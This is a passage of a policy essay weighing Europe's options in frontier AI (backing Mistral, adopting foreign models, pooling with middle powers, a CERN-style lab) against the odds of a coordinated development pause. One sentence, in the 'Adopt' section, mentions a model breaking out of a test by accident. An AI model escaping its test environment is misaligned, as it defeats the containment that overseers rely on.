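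Anyone who accepts the race argument would worry about a company founded to catch up, because it has the most to gain from carrying on while others wait. Its government will also have told voters that catching up is the goal. The first heading in the open letter is "Simplification over Suffocation". European jurisdiction helps less than it seems to, because the Commission could keep a dangerous Mistral model off the market, but the AI Act gives it no clear power to stop Mistral from training one. Governments could fix part of this by making public money conditional on a promise to join any pause that the leading developers and their governments agree on.

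Another developer might instead improve safety across the industry. Amodei believes in a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice spreads because recruits and customers start asking its rivals for the same. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice swayed them. He says this works best for the leading company but works to some extent for others. A European developer could do the same if it had a safety practice that others lacked. Mistral does not seem to have such a practice, and it has yet to publish a safety framework.

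A home industry could also help Europeans judge when to slow down. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that Europe doesn't need to win the race to build ever larger models, but that the ability to evaluate AI systems grows with experience at the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute is at least a partial exception, since it evaluates frontier models without building them.

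Most critics of the plan object to its cost. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal AI company Legora, thinks a competitive European frontier lab is unrealistic. Shamir, who favours trying, points out that Meta will invest $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trails OpenAI and Anthropic. SPRIND's billion is well under one per cent of Leicht's estimate for a group of democracies. If the critics are right about cost, the race argument is also much weaker, because a lab that never gets near the frontier cannot spoil a short pause.

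Cornelißen objects instead that a company in Cologne would be relying on someone else's model whether it came from Paris or San Francisco, though the one from Paris would be under a better legal system. He would rather every customer prepared to switch suppliers. He also notes that Mensch sells models, while some of Mensch's opponents run businesses that depend on buying them.

### Adopt

Von der Leyen said in September that to draw the greatest value from frontier technology, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology." This is weaker than the claim in several reports that she wants Europe to drop out of the frontier race, but it was still a marked change from the previous year, when she called European AI essential to the continent's independence. She did not tell anyone to stop building, and the Commission's actions have been mixed. 观察者网's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了*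 (2026), relaying a Politico report, mentions the €30 billion plan for gigafactories and a frontier model in all the EU's official languages, which a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn is already training.

Junestrand wants public and private money to go into using AI well. Jim Hagemann Snabe, who advises the Commission on AI, also puts productivity first. Only about 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, according to 虎嗅网, so there is plenty of room to expand its use.

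Adoption adds no developer to the race. It also fits the other half of von der Leyen's speech, because a region without a frontier developer gives up little by asking for frontier development to slow down. That makes the request easy to dismiss, since an American executive can reply that people who are behind always want the leaders to wait. Europe would also rely on foreign developers and governments to decide when to stop, with fewer experts of its own to judge those decisions.

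In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron goes further than von der Leyen and rejects the race altogether. He argues that no superpower could use AI as a military or economic superweapon without bringing down the world order it belongs to, so Europe need not fear being left without one. This form of deterrence may hold between governments, but it does nothing about a criminal with a downloaded model or a model that breaks out of a test by accident, which are the cases Europeans have actually seen.

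A more calculating version is a bargain in which America supplies the models and Europe supplies the factories. Anton Leicht now backs the idea, though he once found Europe's talk of "industrial AI" uninspiring. Caffarra (2026) replies in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* that the bargain would deepen Europe's capture by American companies. If she is right, the Commission would find it even harder to recall an American model.

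Mensch's supporters add that a region loses skills when it loses its labs. Frontier developers train the researchers who later start companies, and people who want to do that work will move to where it is done. A European regulator would want to hire the same researchers.

### Pool with other middle powers

Shamir wants France, Germany and the Netherlands to work with Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. They could agree on how to evaluate models and track incidents, then buy jointly and invest in one another's companies. He gives the merger of Aleph Alpha with the Canadian developer Cohere as an early example. More ambitiously, several governments could pool their purchases, as governments did for the Eurofighter combat aircraft.

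Von der Leyen has taken up the part about evaluation, promising to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing, verification and early warning. She also proposed making Canada an "associate member" of the EU (European Commission, *State of the Union Address 2026 by Ursula von der Leyen*, 2026).

Pooled testing looks like the good option with the least downside for safety, because it does not add another developer. If eight governments published the same finding about a dangerous model, the US government would find it harder to ignore than a complaint from the EU. Pooled testing also gives smaller countries their own evidence about whether an American warning is justified.

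Pooled development is more of a gamble. If three middle-power developers each joined the four in the earlier example, the chance of a complete pause would fall from 0.66 to 0.48. If the three merged and joined as one, it would fall only to 0.59. But the merged company would have more money and chips than any one of the three, so it would be more likely to get close enough to the frontier for its choices to matter.

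Europe is not yet pooling its own efforts. In an interview for *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026), Piotr Sankowski, who signed the October letter, blames national silos. The Eurofighter is a mixed precedent for joint projects. France took part in the early planning but left in 1985 and built its own aircraft, the Rafale. Europe's leading AI developer is in Paris, so a joint AI project could easily bring an argument about who should lead.

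### A CERN for AI

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, together in 1954 because none of them could afford the machines alone. The Centre for Future Generations wants an equivalent for AI. Its *AI Preparedness* describes a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train frontier models, which would also do safety research and work with partners such as Britain, Canada and Japan. The paper includes the institution among twenty policies that should work across five possible futures, from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own research. It treats the institution as a long-term project, less urgent than steps such as hiring experts and expanding computing capacity.

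A joint laboratory could be easier to stop than a company, because its founding treaty could specify in advance which test results would halt a training run. If the governments intended to honor the treaty, that would raise the laboratory's reliability in a pause well above 0.9. But twenty governments that had spent billions to catch up might not vote to stop just short of the frontier. A treaty that required unanimity to halt a run would be worse than no treaty.

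The comparison with CERN is also slightly misleading. CERN publishes its results, and discoveries such as the Higgs boson can't be misused, whereas a public frontier AI laboratory would need to be as secretive as a defence project.

Someone who co-wrote a paper proposing a CERN for AI now writes in Silicon Continent that they no longer support a publicly funded attempt to compete with the leading companies, and that they are also sceptical of relying on open models.

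A laboratory that did only the safety work would avoid both the cost and the race. The Centre for Future Generations separately proposes that Europe develop ways to verify agreements between rivals, including hardware that tracks where chips are, secure methods of checking computations, and logs that reveal tampering. An American company could then confirm that a Chinese one had stopped training, without seeing the Chinese company's secrets. In the earlier example, raising each developer's reliability from 0.9 to 0.95 helped the pause more than adding a fifth developer hurt it. These tools would also give Europe something to offer in talks between Washington and Beijing, but both would have to trust European equipment inside their most sensitive data centres, and neither has said it would.
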